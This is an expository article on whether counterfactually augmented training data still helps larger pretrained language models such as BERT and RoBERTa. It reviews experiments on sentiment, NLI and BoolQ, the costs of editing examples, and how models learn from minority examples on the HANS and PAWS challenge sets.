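# Whether larger pretrained models still need counterfactual data augmentation

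## What counterfactual augmentation is, and why larger models might make it unnecessary

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of existing examples to a language model's training data. An editor changes an example as little as possible and gives the new version whatever label now fits. In the best-known form of the method, the edit reverses the correct answer, so comparing the two versions shows which words determine that answer. Researchers adopted the method because language models often score well on a benchmark by relying on patterns specific to it, and then fail on text from another source.

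Counterfactual augmentation changes only the data used in the second of two training stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of unlabelled text. In the second, fine-tuning, developers train the same network on a much smaller set of labelled examples of a single task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. How much augmentation can add depends on what the network has already learned in pretraining, and Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, suggested that a better-pretrained model has less to gain.

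### A sentence pair and its edit

Much of the research uses a task called natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. Entailment means the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction means it is false, and neutral means the premise doesn't settle it. The examples usually come from the Stanford corpus, SNLI, a set of about 570,000 pairs introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Crowdworkers read a description of a scene and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

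Joshi and He give a pair of this kind. The premise describes a lady standing beside her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something", and the label is entailment. Changing "eating" to "drinking" changes the label to contradiction. Because nothing else changes, the children, the lady and the sentence length now occur once with each label, and only the verb can help a model tell the labels apart.

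Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected such edits on a larger scale, and the result is now called counterfactually augmented data (CAD). They asked crowdworkers to revise a text so that a different label applied, keeping it coherent and changing only what was necessary. In one NLI task, workers edited the hypothesis and left the premise fixed, and in another they did the reverse. Each task covered both of the remaining labels, so each original pair yielded four new ones. In pilot runs, workers took about four minutes to revise a sentence and were paid 65 cents for it.

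### Robust features, spurious features and the tests for them

A feature is any property of the input, such as a word, a name, or the number of words that two sentences share. A robust feature keeps the same relation to the label when the data source changes. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere, and a model that relies on one to make predictions is using a shortcut. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates the difference with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive label. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but hardly any would use "amazing" as a complaint. Eisenstein argues that distinguishing the two words requires knowledge of the task, because correlations alone do not separate them.

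Models need some spurious features to understand a text. Crowdworkers who have to write a contradiction often negate the premise, so in NLI data the word "not" predicts contradiction. A model should not predict contradiction from "not" alone, but it cannot ignore the word either. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such features with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the one the feature predicts. Negation has high necessity and low sufficiency, while a film director's name in a review is low on both.

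Most datasets contain a few minority examples, in which the usual link between a spurious feature and the label does not hold. For instance, if the premise is "The shop is closed" and the hypothesis is "The shop is not open", the label is entailment despite the "not". The argument that larger models might not need counterfactual augmentation depends on these examples.

Researchers use two kinds of test to check whether a model has learned robust features. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data from a different source than the training data. For example, a model fine-tuned on SNLI can be tested on MultiNLI (MNLI), a dataset for the same task whose premises come from ten varied sources of text. A challenge set is narrower and targets a known shortcut with examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS,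 a challenge set that targets word overlap. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists", although it contains every word of the second sentence.

A model may score low on a challenge set without relying on a shortcut. HANS changes the label while keeping the word overlap by using constructions such as the passive, which Joshi and colleagues point out are rare in MNLI. A model may fail because it handles those constructions badly.

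### Two kinds of edit under one name

A year before the CAD experiments, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) used the phrase "counterfactual data augmentation" in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* to describe a label-preserving edit. They swapped gendered words throughout a corpus, so that "The doctor ran because he is late" was joined by a copy with "she", and kept the correct answer the same. Each example (x, y) gains a partner (c(x), y), where c is the swap. CAD instead uses label-flipping edits, which add a partner (x′, y′) in which y′ differs from y.

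Both usages are current. *iFlip* (2026) uses the phrase for label-flipping edits, and *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) uses it for gender swaps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recognise both usages in *CoCoGEC*, a system for correcting grammar, and choose to vary the text around an error while keeping the error and its correction.

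A model can learn what decides the label from label-flipping edits, and what doesn't from label-preserving ones. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) makes a similar distinction between sensitivity tests, where a minimal change to the text should change the prediction, and invariance tests, where an irrelevant change should not. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines invariance formally. Let X(z) be the text as it would have read if some attribute had taken the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to the attribute if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values. The paper proves that, under certain causal assumptions, the best invariant predictor on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on new data where the link between attribute and label has changed. The guarantee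 does not cover changes in what the label itself depends on.

A label-preserving edit requires someone to name the attribute beforehand. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026), which edits inputs at prediction time rather than during training, assumes that the shortcut and its possible values are known. CAD doesn't require this knowledge, because any text an editor leaves unchanged ends up with both labels, whether or not anyone suspected it was a shortcut. CAD also suits words like "not", which an editor can't simply delete without affecting the label.

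One advantage of gender swaps is that a program can apply them to a whole corpus, while CAD weakens the correlation between pronoun and label only in the examples that somebody edited. A large model that has learned thoroughly what determines a label could still give some weight to a pronoun or to an opinion the user has stated. So if gender swaps help such a model, that isn't evidence that it needs CAD, and the swaps could still be useful even if CAD didn't help.

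### Why the edits should work, and where they run out

Film reviews illustrate the reasoning behind CAD. If the reviewers in a dataset tend to dislike horror films, the word "horror" predicts a negative label. An editor can turn a negative horror review into a positive one without removing the word. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) describes how the word then occurs with both labels and genre stops predicting sentiment.

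Joshi and He show the same idea in a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has a robust part, with average yμᵣ, and a spurious part, with average yμₛ. Both parts predict the label in the training data, so a least-squares fit gives weight to both. Augmentation then adds an edited copy of every example. The edit shifts the robust part by −2yμᵣ, which moves its average to that of the opposite class, leaves the spurious part unchanged, and reverses the label. The product of the label and the spurious part averages μₛ in the originals and −μₛ in the copies. These averages cancel, as does the correlation between the spurious and robust parts, so the new fit gives the spurious part no weight.

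By the same arithmetic, augmentation can hurt when the edits are incomplete. In the pizza example, an editor could have changed "two" to "three" and left the verb alone, and the hypothesis would still have contradicted the premise. If every editor changes the verb instead, the number stays the same while the label flips, just as a spurious feature does, so the fitted model drops it too. Joshi and He derive a threshold for when this happens often enough to matter. With unit variances, and with μᵣ and μₛ both of length one, augmentation does more harm than good if the edited features account for less than about 77 per cent of the squared length of μᵣ. They measure the error on test data in which the spurious part is unrelated to the label. The mechanism might carry over to real text, but the figure should not, because real text is not linear and Gaussian.

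The linear analysis by Kaushik and colleagues also gives a reason to expect less from CAD as models improve. In the version where the text determines the label, a model gives weight to a spurious feature only when its measurement of the robust one is noisy, and they liken a trained network's imperfect representations to this noise. On that reading, better pretraining would by itself reduce reliance on spurious features. But in the version where the label shapes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion determines what he writes, the spurious feature keeps some weight even without noise.

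### The argument in three premises

The case that Joshi and He make against CAD for stronger models takes a different route, through minority examples. It has three premises:

1. Larger or better-pretrained models generalise better from minority examples.
2. Ordinary datasets contain enough minority examples to reveal the robust features.
3. CAD reveals few robust features beyond those.

If all three premises hold, CAD adds little for such models. Premise 1 comes from *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020), which traced the robustness of pretrained models to the few training examples that break a pattern.

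Premise 1 would be doubtful if larger models, fine-tuned on the same data, relied on a shortcut as heavily as small ones. It could also fail if larger models did better on challenge sets for some reason unrelated to minority examples. To test this, researchers could delete those examples from the training data and check whether the larger models keep their advantage. If they did, CAD might still be unnecessary, but Premise 1's explanation would be wrong.

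Premise 2 is plainly false for some datasets. If every positive review in a dataset is of a romance, a model of any size has no exceptions to learn from. Datasets with a handful of exceptions are harder to judge, because how many are "enough" depends on the model and, as Tu and colleagues note, on the pattern. It would be evidence against the premise if a large model kept a shortcut after ordinary fine-tuning, then dropped it after training on a modest number of additional exceptions but not after training on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

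Premise 3 depends on the people who write the edits. Joshi and He sort edits into perturbation types, such as adding a negation, changing a number or replacing a word, and a crowdworker in a hurry may use only one or two. CAD with a wider range of types might reveal features that are hard to detect in ordinary data. If it then outperformed an equal number of ordinary examples in a large model, the premise would be true only of the older collections. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* also warns that annotators who must rewrite examples without negation may introduce another shortcut, in which case CAD would harm the model.

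### Help compared with what, and scale in which sense

"CAD helps" can mean that it improves on the original data alone, or that it improves on the same amount of ordinary data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested both in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, using three training sets: 1,700 original SNLI pairs, the same pairs together with their edited versions (8,300 in all), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. If the second set gives better results than the first, CAD helps, though perhaps only because there is more data. If it gives better results than the third, CAD helps more than the same number of ordinary examples. Premise 3 concerns this size-matched comparison, but the comparison with the first set may matter more to someone who has 1,700 labelled examples and can't get more.

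Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, fix the budget instead of the number of examples, because an edit can be cheaper than a new question. They put the prices at about 20 cents for an edit and 60 cents for a new question. At those prices, CAD could be the better purchase even if each edited example helped the model no more than an ordinary one.

Testing the conclusion about large models requires comparing the performance of models trained on CAD and on ordinary data at more than one model size. A large model's high score after training on CAD doesn't show that CAD helped if the model scores equally well without it. A shrinking gap is also not conclusive when both scores are close to the maximum, because they have little room to differ.

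"Scale" is ambiguous too. It can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) or the amount of pretraining text. BERT (2018) has a base version with 110 million parameters and a large version with 340 million, both pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text, so going from base to large changes the parameter count. RoBERTa (2019) has the same architecture and sizes but was pretrained on about 160 gigabytes of text, so it differs from a BERT model of the same size in its pretraining.

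Joshi and He use both senses. They cite the finding that larger models generalise better from minority examples, then compare BERT with RoBERTa on the same counterfactual data and describe RoBERTa as the model with more pretraining data. That comparison is evidence about better pretraining but doesn't settle the effect of parameter count. There is less evidence from large language models. As late as October 2026, *COFFEQA* (2026) reported that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning them had received limited attention.

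## Counterfactual data against the same amount of ordinary data

The 2019 paper that introduced CAD included a size-matched comparison. Kaushik and colleagues set aside the longest fifth of the film reviews in a standard IMDb dataset and took 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. For each review, two workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, edited the text to reverse its sentiment. Over four weeks the researchers read all the edits, rejected about 2 per cent and kept one at random for each original. That left 1,707 pairs of original and edited reviews for training and 488 for testing.

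Some workers swapped adjectives, so that a "captivating" thriller became a "mind numbing" one. Others turned praise into sarcasm by putting it in quotation marks, or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Two workers given the same review seldom changed the same words. On average, both altered about 26 per cent of the positions that either of them altered, and only 16 per cent in the longest reviews. So a review can usually be reversed in several ways, but the training set contains only one of them.

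As an extra check on the NLI sentence pairs, three new workers judged whether each edited pair had its intended label. The researchers settled any disagreements and discarded about 9 per cent of the data. This left 6,664 edited training pairs, made from roughly 1,670 originals, which later papers call the seeds.

### Five classifiers on edited reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the reviews. The support vector machine (SVM) and the naive Bayes model use word counts and ignore word order. The Bi-LSTM is a small recurrent network that processes the words in sequence, here without any pretraining. The ELMo model is a similar network that uses word representations learned by a larger network from unlabelled text. BERT, in its base version, is pretrained throughout. Each cell below gives accuracy on the original test reviews, then accuracy on the edited ones, in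 per cent.

| Training reviews | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 74.9 / 47.3 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 81.9 / 66.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 / 91.2 | 50.9 / 88.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 63.8 / 82.0 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 86.1 / 91.2 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 85.0 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 82.4 / 61.1 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
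| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 84.3 / 42.8 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 86.5 / 64.3 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 edited | 87.8 / 76.2 | 85.2 / 48.4 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 88.3 / 84.6 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

After training on 1,700 original reviews, the SVM did no better than guessing on edited reviews, where its accuracy was 29 points lower than on originals. The drop was 24 points for the Bi-LSTM, 15 for the ELMo model and 5 for BERT. Kaushik and colleagues, who proposed CAD in the same paper, suggested that BERT had perhaps benefited from pretraining on a larger body of text in which the spurious patterns did not hold. The later argument against using CAD with stronger models is similar.

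The third and fourth rows use training sets of the same size. On edited reviews, CAD beat ordinary reviews by 9 points for BERT and by 31 to 43 points for the other models. Much of that difference arises because BERT had fewer errors to correct. After ordinary training it misclassified only 13.9 per cent of the edited reviews, and CAD removed about 65 per cent of those errors. For the other four models, CAD removed between 72 and 83 per cent. By that measure the other models benefited only a little more than BERT, although their gains in points were three or four times as large.

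The second number in every cell may also overstate the benefit of CAD, because some of the advantage on edited reviews could be familiarity with how crowdworkers edit. The same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits, following the same instructions, so a model trained on CAD has already seen text of that kind. Edited reviews are recognisable too, since a BERT classifier told them from originals 77 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

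BERT's small loss may likewise depend on who did the editing. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had researchers rather than crowdworkers edit the test examples of ten datasets. On IMDb, a BERT model trained on ordinary reviews scored 93.8 per cent on the originals and 84.2 on the researchers' versions, a drop of almost 10 points. The nearest equivalent in the table above, BERT trained on 19,000 originals, dropped by 5 points. The researchers' edits didn't confuse people, who scored 94.3 per cent on the originals and 93.9 on the edited versions.

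### Reviews from other sources

A better test uses text that nobody edited. Kaushik and colleagues applied the models trained on 3,400 film reviews to Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. In each table cell, the first number is accuracy after training on counterfactually augmented data (CAD) and the second is accuracy after training on ordinary reviews.

| Test data | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
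|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 77.1 / 74.7 | 82.6 / 66.9 | 82.7 / 65.9 | 78.4 / 79.1 | 85.1 / 80.0 |
| Twitter | 66.5 / 61.2 | 73.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 55.3 | 70.0 / 69.5 | 82.9 / 79.3 |
| Yelp | 87.6 / 81.8 | 89.6 / 77.5 | 86.2 / 78.0 | 87.2 / 82.0 | 89.4 / 85.3 |

CAD did better than the same amount of ordinary data in fourteen of the fifteen comparisons, so its benefit for sentiment didn't come only from extra data. The gains don't shrink consistently as pretraining improves. Averaged over the three sources, BERT gained 4.3 points, about as much as the SVM, which has no pretraining. The ELMo model gained under 2 points, while naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM each gained more than 12.

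Those last two figures shrank in a later comparison. The three original test sets contained unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a classifier that favoured one label could score much higher or lower as a result. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik and colleagues balanced the labels and repeated the comparison. On Amazon reviews, the advantage of CAD for naive Bayes fell from 15.7 points to 4.3. For a Bi-LSTM, this time with an added attention mechanism, it was 2.5 points rather than 16.8.

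BERT still gained from CAD on new sources. With balanced labels, CAD raised its accuracy from 80.0 to 83.3 per cent on Amazon, from 72.6 to 82.8 on Twitter and from 84.3 to 86.6 on Yelp. The average gain was 5.3 points, against 4.1 for the SVM, 5.7 for naive Bayes and 3.9 for the Bi-LSTM. BERT relied less on the patterns that the edits were meant to break, yet gained about as much from the edits as the models without pretraining. For sentiment classification with a model the size of BERT-base, this counts against the idea that pretraining makes CAD redundant.

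### BERT on edited sentence pairs

BERT's resilience did not carry over to NLI. Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned it on four sets of sentence pairs, with these accuracies:

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Edited premise | Edited hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300, original and edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

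BERT trained on the seeds alone lost more than 32 points when workers had changed the premise. When trained on the full SNLI corpus, which has 300 times as much data, it lost 36 points. Edited premises are a severe test because the label changes while the hypothesis stays the same. Each hypothesis in that test set therefore appears with two different labels, and a model that ignores the premise can do little better than always pick the most common label.

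Many SNLI models partly ignore the premise. A Bi-LSTM trained on only the hypotheses from the full corpus classified 69 per cent of the original test pairs correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would give about 35 per cent. Its accuracy was 60 per cent when trained on the hypotheses from 8,300 ordinary pairs, and 44 per cent with those from 8,300 pairs of CAD. The edits therefore weakened this reliance on the hypothesis, and they raised BERT's accuracy on edited premises by 20 points over the same amount of ordinary data.

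On ordinary SNLI pairs, BERT trained on CAD scored 4.3 points lower than BERT trained on as many originals. Kaushik and colleagues did not test the NLI models on pairs from another source, as they had done for sentiment. The edited test pairs have the same weakness as the edited reviews, because the same process produced the training data.

### What an edit costs

Khashabi and colleagues compared edits with new examples at a fixed budget using BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, each paired with a paragraph containing the answer. They asked crowdworkers to flip the answer by adding or removing at most four words in the question. For example, a question about whether a television series will have a fourth season might become one about whether it had a third. The workers could see a RoBERTa model's confidence in its answer as they edited, and were encouraged to continue until that confidence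 was low. This produced about 17,000 questions in 4,000 clusters, each made up of a seed question and its edits.

Suppose a new question costs one unit and an edit costs r units. A cluster of c questions contains one seed and c − 1 edits, so it costs 1 + (c − 1)r, and a budget b buys C clusters, where

b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C.

If a new question costs one unit, a budget of 1,500 units buys 1,500 new questions. The same budget could instead buy clusters of four, each with one new question and three edits of it. If an edit costs as much as a new question, the budget buys 375 clusters, which is also 1,500 questions. If an edit costs a third as much, each cluster costs two units and the budget buys 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions.

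Khashabi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on sets of this kind. When an edited question cost a third as much as a new one, they found that using edits gave a benefit of about 10 per cent on 339 BoolQ questions edited by Gardner and colleagues' experts, and about 5 per cent on 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset. Edits remained the better purchase until they cost about 0.6 times as much as new questions. When the prices were equal, the sets contained the same number of questions, and clustered questions worked as well as independent ones on two of the three test sets. Much of the benefit at low prices therefore came from having more questions, though the experiment also shows that an edit can be about as useful as a new question.

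The same paper also reports results for two larger training sets of similar size, the full BoolQ training set, with about 9,400 questions, and the training portion of the edited collection, with about 9,700. RoBERTa-large transferred better to MultiRC after training on the edited collection, scoring 76.5 per cent against 70.3 after training on BoolQ. It did slightly worse on the experts' edits (69.3 against 71.1) and much worse on the ordinary BoolQ test (78.6 against 86.1).

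Low price is the weakest argument for edited questions. Khashabi and colleagues knew what they had paid for an edit, but they guessed that a new question would typically cost 60 cents.

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, compared how long annotators took to write and to edit NLI examples. Annotators wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. Some started from empty text boxes, and others could edit a copy of the premise or a similar sentence. Every version took 3 to 4 minutes per prompt, although the researchers had expected editing to be quicker. The task differs somewhat from CAD, because annotators adapted a sentence to fit a label instead of changing an existing example to reverse its label. Still, the result suggests that the price ratio of edited to new examples is near 1 for NLI, well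 above the 0.6 at which edits stopped being worthwhile on BoolQ.

The timings from the original CAD project look no better. Workers in its pilot runs spent about as long on one edited sentence as Bowman's annotators did on three labelled pairs, though the two groups are hard to compare because Bowman and colleagues employed 19 professional annotators and Kaushik and colleagues recruited hundreds of people online. Each verification cost another 15 cents, and the whole collection cost $10,778. Experts can be faster. The researchers in Gardner and colleagues' project took 1 to 3 minutes per edit on most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand, but they were writing test sets, which need only a few hundred examples.

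Training a commercial model also costs money. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) estimates that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini costs about $60 after adding 108,000 human-edited examples to an initial 10,000. Choosing the training examples more carefully and keeping their number at 10,000 costs about $5.

### RoBERTa-base on 8,300 pairs

If an edited NLI pair costs about as much as a new one, matching the number of examples also roughly matches the budget. Huang and colleagues made that comparison by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on the seeds, on CAD, or on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs as in CAD. They drew five different sets of ordinary pairs so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky sample. They tested the models on MNLI, which comes from a different source than the training data; the original NLI experiments had no such test. Each round of training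 had 20 runs with randomly chosen settings, and they compared the median scores on MNLI's 20,000 validation pairs.

Models trained on CAD did better than models trained on the seeds alone, but no better than models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. An author who reported only the first comparison could truthfully write that counterfactual augmentation improves generalisation. For BERT tested on original SNLI pairs, increasing the training data from 1,670 seeds to 8,300 pairs of CAD raised accuracy from 72.2 to 73.5 per cent, while increasing it to 8,300 ordinary pairs raised accuracy to 77.8 per cent. The gain over the seeds is therefore weak evidence that reversing the labels caused it.

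Comparisons with the unaugmented data alone are still common. In its augmentation experiment, *iFlip* compares a model trained on N originals with one trained on the originals plus their counterfactuals. *Macro* (2026), a method for generating counterfactuals in several languages, does the same with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. Its counterfactuals improved accuracy on both datasets, while those from a rival method lowered it by 0.8 and 2.2 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning had already achieved most of the improvement over the untrained model, which left limited room for further gains. This would be expected if larger models needed CAD less, but without a size-matched set of ordinary data, the experiment cannot show whether more ordinary data would have improved accuracy as much.

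Huang and colleagues also used two collections of diagnostic examples. One has automatically generated tests of antonyms, numerical reasoning, word overlap, negation, differences in length and spelling errors. The other covers word meaning, sentence structure, logic and background knowledge. In most categories, CAD and the size-matched data gave similar scores. HANS, the word-overlap challenge set, did not distinguish them because performance never rose above 3 per cent.

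The exception was the negation test, which appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This leaves the correct label unchanged but adds a word that often goes with contradiction. RoBERTa-base did worse after training on CAD than on either of the other sets. The comparison with the seeds is more damaging, because the CAD set contains all of them plus 6,600 more labelled pairs, yet the model became less robust. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, and Joshi and He later confirmed this by counting labels in the same data.

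### Fewer distinct phrases

One possible reason for the tie on MNLI is that edited pairs repeat themselves. A seed and its four edits share most of their words, whereas five ordinary pairs may describe five different scenes. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct sequences of one to four words in each training set:

| Length of sequence | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 pairs of CAD | 1,700 seeds |
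|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Two words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| Three words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| Four words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

CAD has about 70 per cent as many distinct four-word sequences as ordinary data of the same size. It has five times as many pairs as the seeds but only twice as many distinct four-word sequences. Huang and colleagues suggest that this doubling, rather than the reversed labels, may account for the improvement over the seeds. Their evidence is a correlation across three training sets that also differ in other ways, so it doesn't rule out that the edits themselves helped. If only diversity mattered, CAD should have done worse than the ordinary pairs on MNLI, but it did equally well, so the edits may have made up for some of the missing variety.

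Repetition could also explain why CAD did well on sentiment and not on NLI. In the sentiment experiments, edits made up half the training reviews, replacing 1,700 new reviews. In the NLI experiments, they made up four fifths of the pairs, replacing 6,600 new pairs, so they reduced variety much more. Consistent with this, Joshi and He found that on MNLI, CAD beat the same number of SNLI pairs only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

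Two studies of machine-written counterfactuals for sentiment are consistent with the same explanation. *CREST* (2023) reports that adding edits equal to 4 per cent of the IMDb data improved accuracy on every other source, but that accuracy on those sources began to fall when the edits reached 85 per cent. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger and more varied rewrites, which in some settings were better training data than people's minimal edits.

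Removing shortcuts from training data can conflict with making it more varied. When Bowman and colleagues' annotators edited a copy of the premise, the label was much harder to predict from the hypothesis alone. A model given only the hypothesis scored 40.4 per cent on this data, against 57.9 on hypotheses written from scratch. But the edited data was less useful for training models for other tasks. Bowman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 8,500 pairs of one kind or the other, and then on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. The average score was 72.2 after the pairs written from scratch and 69.6 after the edited ones. With XLNet-large, another pretrained model, the scores were 67.7 and 67.0. Bowman and colleagues think that an empty text box encourages a useful kind of creativity, and that this benefit outweighs the harm from words that reveal the label.

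### One model size

The case against CAD for stronger models depends on how CAD's accuracy advantage over the same amount of ordinary training data changes from one model to another. Huang and colleagues measured this advantage only for RoBERTa-base, and on MNLI it was about zero.

A single value of D near zero has at least two explanations. RoBERTa-base might already have learned whatever the edits could teach it from pretraining and ordinary examples, in which case D should be positive for a weaker model. Or the edits might be too repetitive to beat ordinary data in any model, in which case D would be no higher for a weaker model than for a stronger one. If the second explanation is right, the result has nothing to do with scale, and better edits could change it.

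Comparing papers does not isolate the effect of model size, because none of the comparisons varies only the number of parameters. Khashabi and colleagues used the larger version of RoBERTa, but they also changed the task, the editing instructions and the test data. The sentiment experiments give D for several models on one task, and with balanced labels BERT's value was no lower than the SVM's, but those classifiers differ in architecture as well as pretraining. Huang and colleagues could have told the two explanations apart by repeating their experiment with a weaker pretrained model on the same 8,300 pairs.

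## How pretrained models learn from the few examples that break a pattern

The argument against using CAD with stronger models starts from an experiment by Tu and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on two large datasets and tested them on challenge sets where a known shortcut fails. They then deleted the minority examples from the training data and tested the models again. They used no counterfactual edits, so their results bear on Premise 1 (stronger models generalise better from minority examples) and partly on Premise 2 (ordinary datasets contain enough of them).

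### Two challenge sets

For NLI, Tu and colleagues trained on the 393,000 pairs of MNLI and tested on HANS. When every word of an MNLI hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. HANS has 30,000 pairs with this property, and half of them are not entailments. McCoy and colleagues generated them from templates to cover three versions of the shortcut:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor".
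- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

A model that always follows the shortcut will label every pair as entailment and score 50 per cent. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent on a sample of the pairs, and crowdworkers averaged 76 per cent.

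The second task was to decide whether two questions are paraphrases. The training data, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), has 364,000 pairs, and those with the same words are usually paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a challenge set for models that rely on this word overlap, largely by swapping words within a sentence. For example, a swap turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" A language model filtered out swaps that sounded unnatural, and five people judged each remaining pair. These swaps are close to label-flipping edits, since a small change reverses the answer while keeping the same words.

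Tu and colleagues tested on 677 PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31 per cent of the pairs in that collection are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31 per cent, and one that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69 per cent.

### Parameters and pretraining text

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, and kept the version that did best on ordinary validation data. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five runs. The first row is for a BERT-base network that started from random values instead of pretrained ones.

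| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Larger models and more pretraining text both improved scores on HANS. Going from base to large, which roughly triples the parameter count, added 8.9 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa. Going from BERT to RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ten times as much text, added 11.6 points at the base size and 5.7 at the large size, though RoBERTa's changed training procedure may account for some of that gain. Increasing either model size or pretraining text helped less when the other was already larger.

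Overall HANS scores overstate how well a model handles examples that break the pattern, because following the pattern is enough to get almost all of the entailment half right. If a model labels all of that half correctly, an overall score of 62.5 means it got only 25 per cent of the other half right, where the pattern gives the wrong answer. RoBERTa-large's score of 77.1 would mean 54 per cent.

More pretraining and more parameters brought almost no benefit on PAWS. The pretrained models scored between 36.1 and 42.6 per cent, a difference of about 44 question pairs, and the network without pretraining scored within that range. More parameters raised BERT's score by 4 points and lowered RoBERTa's by 3, though RoBERTa-large's scores varied considerably between runs. All of the models did much worse than a program that always answers "not a paraphrase".

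### Deleting the minority examples

MNLI is not entirely free of pairs like those in HANS. Tu and colleagues found 727 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and the label is still neutral or contradiction. They suspected that pretrained models did better on HANS because they learned more from these few pairs, and tested the idea as follows:

1. For each neutral or contradiction pair in MNLI, they calculated the percentage of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise.
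2. They ranked these pairs from the highest overlap to the lowest.
3. They deleted pairs from the top of the ranking, in increasing amounts, and fine-tuned the models on what remained.
4. As a control, they deleted the same number of pairs at random.

Deleting training examples at random did not change accuracy on HANS. Deleting the high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model, and deleting more of them lowered it further. With 6.4 per cent of the training data deleted, most of the pretrained models scored near 50 per cent, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest.

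This is strong evidence for Premise 1, because the larger models mostly lost their lead once the exceptions were removed. The label balance changed too little to explain the fall, since neutral and contradiction pairs went from about 67 per cent of the data to about 64 per cent.

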